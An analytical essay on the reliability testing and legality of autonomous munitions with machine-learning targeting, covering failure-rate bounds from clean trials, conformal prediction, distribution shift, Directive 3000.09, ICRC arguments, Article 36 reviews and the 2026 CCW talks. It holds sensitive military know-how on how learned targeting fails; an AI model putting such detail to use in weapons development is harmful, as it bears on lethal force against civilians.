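With a circular error of 10 metres, one round in 16 lands more than 20 metres away, and one in 512 more than 30 metres away. The US Air Force lists the circular error of its JDAM guided bombs as 5 metres or less with satellite signals and 30 metres or less without them, so the figure holds only under stated conditions.

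The dud rate is the share of munitions that fail to explode, and the rate measured in tests can be far from the rate in use. The M85, an Israeli submunition that contains no machine learning, is meant to destroy itself if its main fuze fails, and it was reputed to have a dud rate of around 1 per cent or less. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, investigators working with Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, examined places where M85s had landed and estimated that about 10 per cent had failed.

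Testers can count learned targeting errors as they count duds, but they can extrapolate less from them. Thirty test shots are enough to estimate a gun's circular error, and the bell curve then gives a rough idea of how rare large misses are. No similar curve relates a classifier's common mistakes to its rare ones. A munition that mistakes a harvester for a radar flies accurately to the harvester, which may be eight kilometres from the nearest radar, and testers can learn how often this happens only by observing it.

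A classifier's mistakes also fall unevenly, and almost all of them may affect the owners of one kind of machine. A shell's scatter, by contrast, does not depend on what is near the target. The radar-rule munition's errors would also be concentrated, but on civilian radars that its engineers could name beforehand.

### How many clean trials support a small failure rate

If a munition has a true failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of no failures in 299 trials is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. So if testers see no failures in 299 trials, either the true failure rate is below 1 per cent or they have seen a result that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

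The bound for n clean trials is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. For small p this gives n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to be supported | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The image-classifier munition's original record was 98 correct dives in 100 trials. The upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 6 per cent, three times the observed rate, so the record supports much less than it seems to.

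These numbers do not depend on how many different pictures are possible. If the aim is to show that surprises are rare, 299 well-chosen trials give equally strong evidence for a network with 10^9864 possible inputs and for a fuze with two. Wallach says that only exhaustive testing can establish whether a complex adaptive system will behave in an uncertain manner, and that such testing is very costly if not impossible. That is true if the aim is to rule out every surprise.

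Choosing the trials well is the hard part. If testers make ten dives at each of 30 vehicles, and the network treats all ten views of a vehicle alike, the testers have 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the bound is about 10 per cent instead of 1. Showing a frozen network the same picture 299 times counts as a single trial.

Repeating the test until it succeeds also invalidates the bound. Suppose developers retrain the network after each failed test and run another 299 trials, and every version has a true failure rate of 1 per cent. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure, so by the fourteenth version the chance that at least one has passed is 51 per cent. An army buying the weapon would need to know how many earlier versions failed the test.

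Cost limits the trials further. If each test dive destroys a munition worth $50,000, 2,995 dives cost about $150 million. Testers can instead carry the munition's camera over the range on an ordinary aircraft and record when it would have dived. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties before anyone has statistical confidence in it. But simulated trials only bound the failure rate in the simulator, so testers still have to show that the simulator resembles field conditions.

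### Conformal prediction

A bound on the failure rate does not help an operator judge the current camera image. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches a guarantee to each new output by replacing the single label with a set of labels. The set contains the correct label in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent.

1. Developers set aside 99 labelled pictures that they did not use in training.
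2. For each one they calculate a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the network gave to the correct label.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new picture, the software lists every label whose strangeness would be 0.80 or less, which means every label with a confidence of at least 20 per cent.

If the network scores a new picture as 94 per cent "radar vehicle", 5 per cent "lorry" and 1 per cent "tank", the set contains only "radar vehicle". If the scores are 70, 25 and 5 per cent, the set contains "radar vehicle" and "lorry". Designers could let the munition dive only when "radar vehicle" is the only label in the set.

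The new picture and the 99 stored ones make 100. If the new one comes from the same source as the others, its strangeness is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90 per cent probability of ranking among the lowest 90, and whenever it does, the correct label is in the set. This proof does not depend on any facts about the network, so a poor network gets the same guarantee as a good one. However, a poor network's sets are larger, which means the munition seldom dives.

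The proof assumes that the new picture and the stored ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, as with cards from a shuffled pack. This assumption fails when the stored pictures come from a test range in summer and the new one comes from a war in winter, which is the distribution shift that makes stated confidence unreliable. The 90 per cent is also an average over the possible choices of stored pictures. For one particular choice of 99 pictures, the true figure typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points, and for 9,999 by about 0.3.

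Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers sets of labels and does not directly limit the share of dives that are wrong. Suppose the munitions' cameras pick up 1,000 objects, 50 of them radar vehicles. The software gives those 50, and also 100 lorries, the single label "radar vehicle". For the other 850 objects, its set of labels includes the correct one. The correct label is then in the set for 900 of the 1,000 objects, exactly as guaranteed. If the munitions dive on everything labelled only "radar vehicle", 100 of their 150 dives are on lorries.

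In 2023, Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès published a method that addresses this problem for batches of candidates by selecting some of them while keeping the expected share of wrong selections below a chosen limit. A company screening drug molecules can use it directly, but a munition that dives on its first match doesn't evaluate the rest of the batch. Its designers would have to adapt the method or guarantee something other than the expected share of wrong selections.

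### An average that hides the towns

Suppose the sets contain the correct label in 95 per cent of cases in open terrain but in only 45 per cent of cases in towns. If open terrain supplies 90 per cent of the cases, the overall figure is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.90.

Although the guarantee of 90 per cent holds on average, the munition is nearly useless, or worse, wherever there are houses. If a commander who has read only the average sends half her munitions into towns, the figure falls to 70 per cent, and if she sends all of them there, it falls to 45 per cent.

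One solution is to calibrate each group separately, with one threshold for open terrain and another for towns. This works, but each group needs its own pictures. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three times of day make 60 combinations. Supporting a 1 per cent failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure in each combination, or 17,940 in total. Even if the true rate were 1 per cent in all 60, about three would complete their trials without a failure by chance.

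The figure for a group can conceal large differences between smaller groups within it. The figure for towns, for example, may be an average of good results on main streets and terrible ones beside building sites, where cranes look like masts. Splitting the groups until each contained a single picture would produce a guarantee for every picture, which would come close to the engineer's claim about a given input. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) proved that no method can provide this in a useful form without further assumptions about the data. When hardly any two inputs are alike, a method that works for every possible source of data has to give sets too large to be informative.

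Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Candès (2025) describe a workable compromise in *Conformal prediction with conditional guarantees*. Developers list the groups they care about, which may overlap, and the method provides the chosen level of coverage in each. They could list towns, snow and dusk without collecting a separate set of pictures for every combination. The guarantee holds for towns and for snow, but not necessarily for towns in snow unless the developers list that combination too.

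### Guarantees when conditions change

If the army knows how the field will differ from the test range, it can reweight the stored pictures. Suppose towns made up 10 per cent of the test pictures but will make up half of the missions. The developers count each town picture five times and each open-terrain picture 0.56 times, then find the threshold as before. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that this restores the guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed and the developers know the weights. An army may know that it is heading for a town, but it is much less likely to know how many lorries the enemy has covered in new netting. Reweighting also can't account for the netting if none of the test pictures show it.

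A more cautious approach guards against every change up to a stated size. In 2025 Liviu Aolaritei and colleagues analysed shifts in which every input changes slightly and a small share of inputs changes in any way. Roughly, if 5 per cent of the objects in the field are arbitrary new ones and the software gets all of them wrong, coverage of 90 per cent falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. If 40 per cent are new, it falls to 54 per cent. The mathematics holds in both cases, but somebody has to choose the percentage before the launch, and the right figure depends partly on what the enemy does.

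Other methods adjust the prediction sets during use. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed enlarging the sets after each miss and shrinking them after each success. Over a long run, coverage stays close to the chosen level even if an opponent picks the inputs. This suits electricity forecasts, where the right answer arrives the next day. Loitering munitions seldom provide such feedback, and where they do, the software enlarges its sets only after a wrong strike.

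### What American policy asks of testers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. In the glossary, minimising means reducing these risks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, rather than to the lowest possible level, which would require never firing.

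The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. This is sensible, because a drone with a small warhead should not have to meet the same numerical threshold as a missile battery near an airport.

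Some of the directive's requirements don't fit the 3/n rule. The directive defines failure to include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, and it requires weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. Suppose a test team tries 299 disguises and none of them fools the network. The team didn't draw these at random from the disguises an enemy might use, so the result doesn't support a failure rate of 1 per cent. A cleverer enemy may succeed on its first attempt. The result is still useful as evidence of how hard the network is to fool.

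Kapusta and colleagues, who are defence officials and contractors, express the goal as an "assurance claim" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while it operates within its defined scope. Developers support the claim with a structured argument and evidence, and must keep renewing it after the system is fielded. The risks include those that come from not understanding the other risks. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect, and may be unable to complete a sufficient evaluation without it.

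Browne and Bailey propose a test of "justified confidence", which they illustrate with a system that errs 5 per cent of the time in ideal conditions and perhaps more in unusual ones. Whether 5 per cent is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. They also point out that a program can reach level 7 of 9 on the Pentagon's usual technology readiness scale, which means a prototype has been demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. At 95 per cent confidence, a single successful demonstration rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

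CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would offset the risks if the revision compressed testing and evaluation. A programme that cut its failure-free trials from 2,995 to 299 would save a good deal of time, but the lowest failure rate it could rule out would be ten times higher. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes a congressional watchdog's report published that October. Officials had acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition and counter-camouflage.

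### Setting a threshold

If a weapon's failure rate can be bounded, someone has to decide how low it must be. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues propose a method for deciding this. They treat predictability as a spectrum, which makes the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons hard to apply without a cut-off. They also argue that predictability should not be judged alone, since a highly unpredictable component that can do almost no harm might be acceptable.

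Their method places each possible harm in a grid with five levels of severity, from minimal to major, and five bands of likelihood, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Each square has a risk rating of negligible, low, high or extreme. A major harm counts as low risk at a likelihood of up to 0.20, high risk from 0.20 to 0.60, and extreme risk above that.

These bands are far too wide for weapons. The munition in the earlier search example had a 13 per cent chance of striking a protected object. On the grid, that is a low risk if the harm is major and a negligible risk if it is "serious", one level down. A munition with a one in a million chance would get the same ratings. Blanchard and colleagues present the grid as a starting point and mention continuous scales as an alternative. The bands suggested in MIL-STD-882E, an American military safety standard that Directive 3000.09 cites,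 would suit weapons better because they run down to less than one in a million.

The method's treatment of weak evidence is more useful. Blanchard and colleagues grade the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak, based on the data, the assumptions and how far experts agree. A likelihood in the lowest band with weak knowledge behind it may count the same as one in the next band with strong knowledge, which raises the rating for a major harm from low to high. A munition that had completed 2,995 trials over desert without a failure would have strong evidence for desert and weak evidence for snow. The rating would reflect this difference even though nobody had seen the munition fail in either place.

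The threshold also depends on how much risk a community will accept. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which divides

importance of the threatened principle × how badly the weapon interferes with it

by

importance of the competing interest × how much the weapon serves it.

Suppose the two importance terms are equal and the other terms can each be 2, 4 or 16. Over a desert, slight interference and a large military benefit give 2/16, or about 0.1. Over a town, severe interference and a modest benefit give 16/4, or 4. The higher result favours protecting civilians. Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers on real weapons because people could see them as arbitrary. They want an international forum to settle the thresholds, and acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the community that should decide.

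Wallach reaches a much stricter conclusion from a similar starting point. He multiplies the probability of a bad event by its consequences, and so wants a ban on autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons. Suppose a munition has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly killing three people, and a missile system has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly killing 100,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.03 for the munition and 1 for the missile system. Testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to support the missile system's failure rate, and nobody will run that many. Wallach also thinks it foolish to field weapons that can change their own programming, and argues for a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions. So someone can accept that predictability comes in degrees and still oppose the weapons.

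### The ICRC's objection about swarms

The ICRC's 2026 paper considers swarms with emergent behaviour. Nobody can know for certain how they will perform, so predictions must rest on "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs". The ICRC doubts that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the swarm's effects well enough to direct it or limit what it does. It concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal, if they rely on machine learning.

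The objection cannot be to probability itself, because artillery officers also work with probabilities and the ICRC does not consider all artillery indiscriminate. The ICRC says in its own paper that compliance depends on reliability and accuracy at several points: whether the target profile describes lawful targets, whether the sensor detects what it should, whether the trigger works, and whether the strike lands where it was aimed. If the last three each succeed independently 99 per cent of the time, all three succeed about 97 per cent of the time, which is a probability a commander can use.

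The stronger argument rests on the words "anticipated environmental inputs". A shell's scatter changes little if the enemy parks a new type of lorry nearby, but a swarm's behaviour may change a great deal, and the distribution that testers measured would then no longer apply. The exchangeability assumption fails here again, as it does for a single munition, but swarms make the problem worse because each drone's behaviour is part of the other drones' surroundings.

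Swarms also take many flights to test. Fifteen flights of 20 drones count as 15 trials, not 300, because drones that copy one another do not fail independently. Fifteen clean flights support an upper bound of only about 18 per cent on the failure rate per flight, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299 clean flights and 5,980 drones. Even then, the bound covers how often a flight goes wrong, not how many of its 20 drones dive on the harvester. The same limits apply to swarms that follow written rules, although engineers could simulate those rules on objects nobody had tested.

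Anyone who relies on bounds must therefore assume that cases in the field resemble the tested ones, or differ by no more than a stated amount, and that a rate is the right basis for a commander's decision. The first assumption is factual, and limits on use can make it more likely to hold. After 3,000 error-free approaches to the kinds of ship found in an empty stretch of sea, the assumption is fairly safe for a munition that searches there for ten minutes, but it is not safe for 20 drones over a town whose defenders are trying to fool them.

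The ICRC needs to show either that nobody can put useful limits on what a weapon will meet, or that a rate is not enough even when the limits hold. It can defend the first claim for swarms over towns but not for every autonomous weapon, and it seems to agree, since it supports limits on area, duration and targets. The second claim is a legal premise, because the ICRC holds that commanders must assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon, and they cannot tell from a 1 per cent bound on wrong strikes which strike in a hundred will be wrong.

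## What the laws of war require a user to foresee

A user who foresees too little of what a weapon will do may break the laws of war on weapons and attacks, although no general rule requires weapons to be predictable. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty, such as the United States.

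Which rule a user risks breaking depends on what she cannot foresee.

| Kind of unpredictability | Rules mainly at stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situational uncertainty | Distinction, proportionality and precautions in a particular attack | The radar-rule munition searches an area with a civilian weather radar |
| System unpredictability | The bans on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks | The image-classifier munition searches farmland unlike any in its tests |
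| Interaction effects | Any of these | An enemy decoy draws the munition towards a village |

### Judging every strike before launch

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

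Someone who fires an ordinary missile can apply these rules to one target. With an autonomous weapon, it is less clear when the attack begins. If it began only when the munition selected a target, nobody could make the legal judgement. The ICRC therefore argues in its position paper (October 2025, later updated) that each engagement is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It acknowledges that views differ, but notes that the CCW's amended mines protocol applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

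The user must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. She doesn't need to know which strike will happen if all the possible ones would be lawful. Suppose six transmitters in the search area fit the radar rule. Five are enemy radars in open country, and the sixth is a weather radar on the roof of a school. On the ICRC's reading, five-to-one odds of hitting an enemy radar don't justify a launch. The user has to move the boundary, narrow the frequency limits or use another weapon.

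A strike that would be lawful at launch may be unlawful an hour later because the target's status can change. A civilian bus is a military objective while it takes soldiers to the front, but not on its way home. Tanks and military radars are military objectives by nature, so their status is much more stable, and the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets like these. People's status can change within seconds, when they are wounded or surrender. States also disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, some, including Belgium and France, treat it as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it as a wish to negotiate.

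The military advantage can change too. The ICRC accepts that an attacker may judge the value of striking radars in light of a wider attack on an air-defence system. Suppose an army launches a munition at 10.00 to destroy a radar before an air raid at 11.00. If commanders cancel the raid at 10.30, a munition without a data link will still dive on the radar at 10.45. Destroying the radar then achieves much less, so the same civilian harm may now be excessive.

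The duty to take precautions can affect the choice of weapon. In the ICRC's view, features such as self-deactivation do not satisfy this duty by themselves, and the user may have to choose, where feasible, a weapon that a person can stop. An army that owns both Harpies and Harops might therefore have to use the Harop near a town, because its operator can call off the attack.

A duty to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful is more workable if it means that the user must consider every foreseeable kind of strike, including mistaken ones. Taken literally, it would rule out every weapon, since any shell can go astray. The ICRC also tells users to consider the risk of error and malfunction, which would be pointless if no risk were acceptable. A failure rate of 1 per cent can be part of that assessment, but the user also needs to know what the mistakes might hit, because a 1 per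 cent chance of a dive on a school bus is very different from the same chance of a dive into an empty field.

### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

Some weapons are unlawful however carefully a commander plans the attack. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon can fail this test even if it has no opaque software and its makers understand how it works. In the Second World War, Japan released thousands of balloons carrying bombs to drift across the Pacific to North America, and nobody could aim them at specific targets.

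A related rule bans indiscriminate attacks with otherwise lawful weapons. An artillery shell is a lawful weapon, but a crew that fires it into a town without aiming at a military target breaks this rule. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature unless it can be used lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances, while the rule on attacks depends on the circumstances of the particular attack.

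The ICRC's case against opaque autonomous weapons has five steps.

1. People must judge whether strikes are lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they have to do so by the time they activate it.
2. To make that judgement, they must be able to anticipate what will trigger a strike and what its effects will be.
3. Some weapons work in such opaque ways that people cannot understand, predict or explain their output.
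4. The users of such a weapon cannot direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. The ICRC compares using it to "blind firing".
5. The weapon is therefore indiscriminate by nature, and existing law already bans it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that anyone who uses an opaque weapon is firing blindly. Understanding, predicting and explaining are different abilities, and directing a weapon mainly requires prediction. The technician with long experience using the image-classifier munition over one desert may be able to direct it there without being able to explain it.

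The wording of the ICRC's proposed treaty ban makes this problem worse. The ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Read strictly, it would include a weapon whose effects users can predict very well but cannot explain. States could agree to such a ban, but it would go further than existing law, which requires that users be able to direct the weapon and limit its effects.

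### How far the argument reaches frozen models

The ICRC argues that opacity alone can make a weapon indiscriminate, and that the concern is "heightened" if the weapon can change during an attack. Its example is a weapon whose functioning can change after activation through machine learning, but the argument can still apply to the image-classifier munition, even though its weights are frozen.

Freezing the weights makes it harder to argue that the weapon is unpredictable, because earlier test results still apply. Suppose the army uses the munition only over a desert with no civilians or civilian objects for many kilometres, and 3,000 independent trials there produced no wrong dives. The users still can't say which image might fool the network, but they have good evidence that this rarely happens, and a mistaken dive would hit sand or rock. They can direct the weapon and limit its effects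 well enough. The same trials would be much weaker evidence about a munition that rewrote its weights in flight.

A frozen classifier is therefore probably not indiscriminate by nature if its intended uses are narrow enough. Launching a munition that uses one over snowy farmland may still be an indiscriminate attack. According to the ICRC, an attack is indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon without knowing whether, and which, objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. An operator who does not know whether a combine harvester will trigger a dive lacks that knowledge.

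For frozen models, the rule on attacks may therefore matter more than the ban on indiscriminate weapons. An army can make the ban easier to satisfy by narrowing a weapon's stated uses, but a commander who sends the weapon over a field full of harvesters must still follow the rule on attacks.

### Reviewing a weapon under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break international law. The state's reviewer doesn't know where any particular attack will take place, so she has to consider how the weapon will respond across its expected uses.

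William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a reviewer does not have to consider circumstances in which nobody intends to use the weapon. If the intended use changes, the army needs new legal advice. For example, a reviewer could approve the image-classifier munition for deserts, but the army would have to consult her again before using it over farmland.

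Boothby sets a high standard for testing AI. The tests should reproduce the system's tasks and the nature, sources and quantity of the data it will receive. Testers also need a complete list of the factors that can make the system go wrong, and must check whether it reliably warns the operator when it isn't working as designed. Testers of the image classifier could list bias, hacking and corrupted software, but not every object that the network will mistake for a radar vehicle. Existing detectors of unfamiliar objects often miss those that resemble the target.

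In Boothby's view, commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful within the limits set by the review and the instructions for use. This division of work is sensible because the reviewer can study the software for months, while the commander knows more about the place where the weapon will be used. The ICRC expects more of the user. She should understand how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and how weather, darkness or enemy deception might affect them, just as someone using a laser-guided bomb needs to know that smoke can block the laser. The two views are compatible only if the reviewer's findings reach the commander in a form she can use, such as a note approving the munition "for daytime use over dry, uninhabited ground" rather than an average accuracy figure.

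Article 36 leaves each state to review its own weapons, and states do not have to publish the results. Reviewers in two countries can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same munition without either country finding out. The article does not bind states outside the protocol. Türkiye, one of those states, told the CCW's expert group in September 2026 that each state would conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC considers reviews essential but not a substitute for internationally agreed limits.

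### Whether tested reliability is enough

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers need to predict how a weapon will behave but seldom need to explain why. Most autonomous weapons now in use, such as anti-radar missiles and ship defence guns, have clear targeting parameters and little or no AI. Soldiers can use such a weapon ethically and legally if they know when it will work and when it won't. Their training teaches them this without teaching them to design or repair the weapon.

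Wood expects explanations of AI that really is opaque to help mainly the engineers who design it and look for faults. Users would gain more from working closely with a system until they can reliably predict its behaviour. Explanations could even do harm if they led soldiers to think that an explainable system needed less care.

Wood is right that a user can comply with the law without an explanation, but the argument is most convincing for weapons whose failures soldiers can recognise in advance. Wood says a soldier need not be an engineer to see that a situation is likely to cause an accident. This is true of an anti-radar missile near an airport, but less true of an image classifier near a combine harvester, because even the engineers may not know that the harvester is a problem.

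Boothby, who does not discuss Wood's paper, asks whether test results are enough when a system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons. A network might rely on the gravel of the test range, in which case its results would not carry over to grass. The army could discover this from an explanation that revealed the reliance on gravel, or from a second set of trials on grass if someone thought to run them. Test results can therefore be enough when the conditions of use match those of the tests, and explanations are one way to check that they match.

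Boothby also accepts incomplete explanations. He expects states to treat trust in AI as a matter of degree and to set different thresholds for different uses. A decision to use nuclear weapons might require a trust score of ten out of ten, and other uses of force a high or very high score. He does not explain how testers would calculate the score, so the proposal depends on measurements of opacity that researchers are still developing.

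### Neutral laws and opaque people

Another objection is that the laws of war are neutral between technologies, so lawyers should not single out machine learning. The ICRC agrees that the general rules are neutral, but some states, including Russia, draw a stronger conclusion. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia accepts that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI but sees no convincing case for additional restrictions.

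A technology-neutral legal rule can still be harder to satisfy with one technology than with another. Users of either version of the munition must consider what it might hit by mistake, but this is much easier to find out for the radar rule than for the image classifier. A targeting rule written so badly that nobody could check it would raise the same legal difficulty as an opaque network.

Some laws of war are not neutral about technology. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and later banned blinding lasers. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, shows that the expert group's chair removed a reference to technology from one paragraph of its draft because, he explained, some rules concern specific weapons and do not apply to others. The neutrality of the general rules is therefore no reason to reject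 a special rule for learned targeting, although supporters would still have to show that it was needed.

People are opaque too, since a commander cannot inspect a soldier's brain and soldiers may give poor accounts of why they fired. Boothby replies that people can identify, understand and learn from human errors but may be unable to find out what went wrong in an AI system, at least in time. That seems too favourable to people. The public summary of the investigation into the F/A-18 shootdown did not explain how anyone had mistaken the jet for a missile. Investigators also cannot recreate the situation in which a tired officer made a mistake, as they can by showing a frozen network the same picture again.

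A better reply is that soldiers have legal duties of their own. The CCW GGE on LAWS wrote in its December 2025 draft that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A soldier who sees an enemy surrender must hold fire, and may face trial if he doesn't. His commander can leave that judgement to him but not to a munition, so before launching one she has to make sure that no such judgement will be needed.

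The comparison with people does matter when a commander chooses how to attack. Suppose tests in realistic conditions showed that a munition would hit fewer civilians than a shell or a patrol would, for the same military advantage. The duty to choose means that reduce civilian harm would then favour the munition, even if nobody could explain how its network works. Russia claims that autonomous weapons can have such benefits, but offered the meeting no evidence.

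### What states agreed in 2026

The CCW's expert group spent three years trying to agree on elements of a possible instrument. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four drafts between December 2025 and September 2026.

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It does not use the words "predictable" or "predictability". It mentions machine learning once, in a measure to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This measure would apply to a munition that learned during a flight to attack new kinds of vehicle, but not to the image classifier, whose weights stay the same throughout the mission.

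By July 2026, the draft required the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. In its August working paper, the ICRC urged states to keep this requirement. It also called for tests in "realistic and variable" environments, which would help to reveal a network's problems with snow or grass. It objected that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

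On 3 September the chair circulated a revision. He told the group that some delegations did not regard terms in paragraph 39 (probably the predictability clause) as agreed in the laws of war or as having a shared meaning. He kept the paragraph because many others considered it very important, but added clarifications. He also weakened a requirement that states ensure people understand the weapon, so that states would only have to ensure that people could understand it.

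The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. When the chair presented it to the preparatory meeting, he described a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. He mentioned neither predictability nor machine learning. Austria regretted that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Given this dispute, the report's adoption is not reliable proof that states agree autonomous weapons must be predictable.

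Even the agreed elements may not add new duties. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that paragraphs containing "must" restate existing obligations and apply only to states that already have them. It also said references to human judgement and control should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon.

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the review conference in November, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one state's objection was enough to prevent negotiations.

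The conference ended early on 21 November 2026. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying that the 128 parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Thöni said the process should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate instead. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

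The instrument's legal force is undecided. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the talks, reports that an earlier proposal called for "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and those words were gone by 3.30 in the morning. The mandate Løvold quotes is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", a phrase that contains nothing about predictability or learning.

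Any of the 128 parties can therefore block a clause on predictability during the next two years. A clause about effects that users can anticipate and limit has a better chance of being adopted, because states can present it as restating existing law. But each state could then decide for itself how well its users must anticipate a frozen classifier's mistakes.
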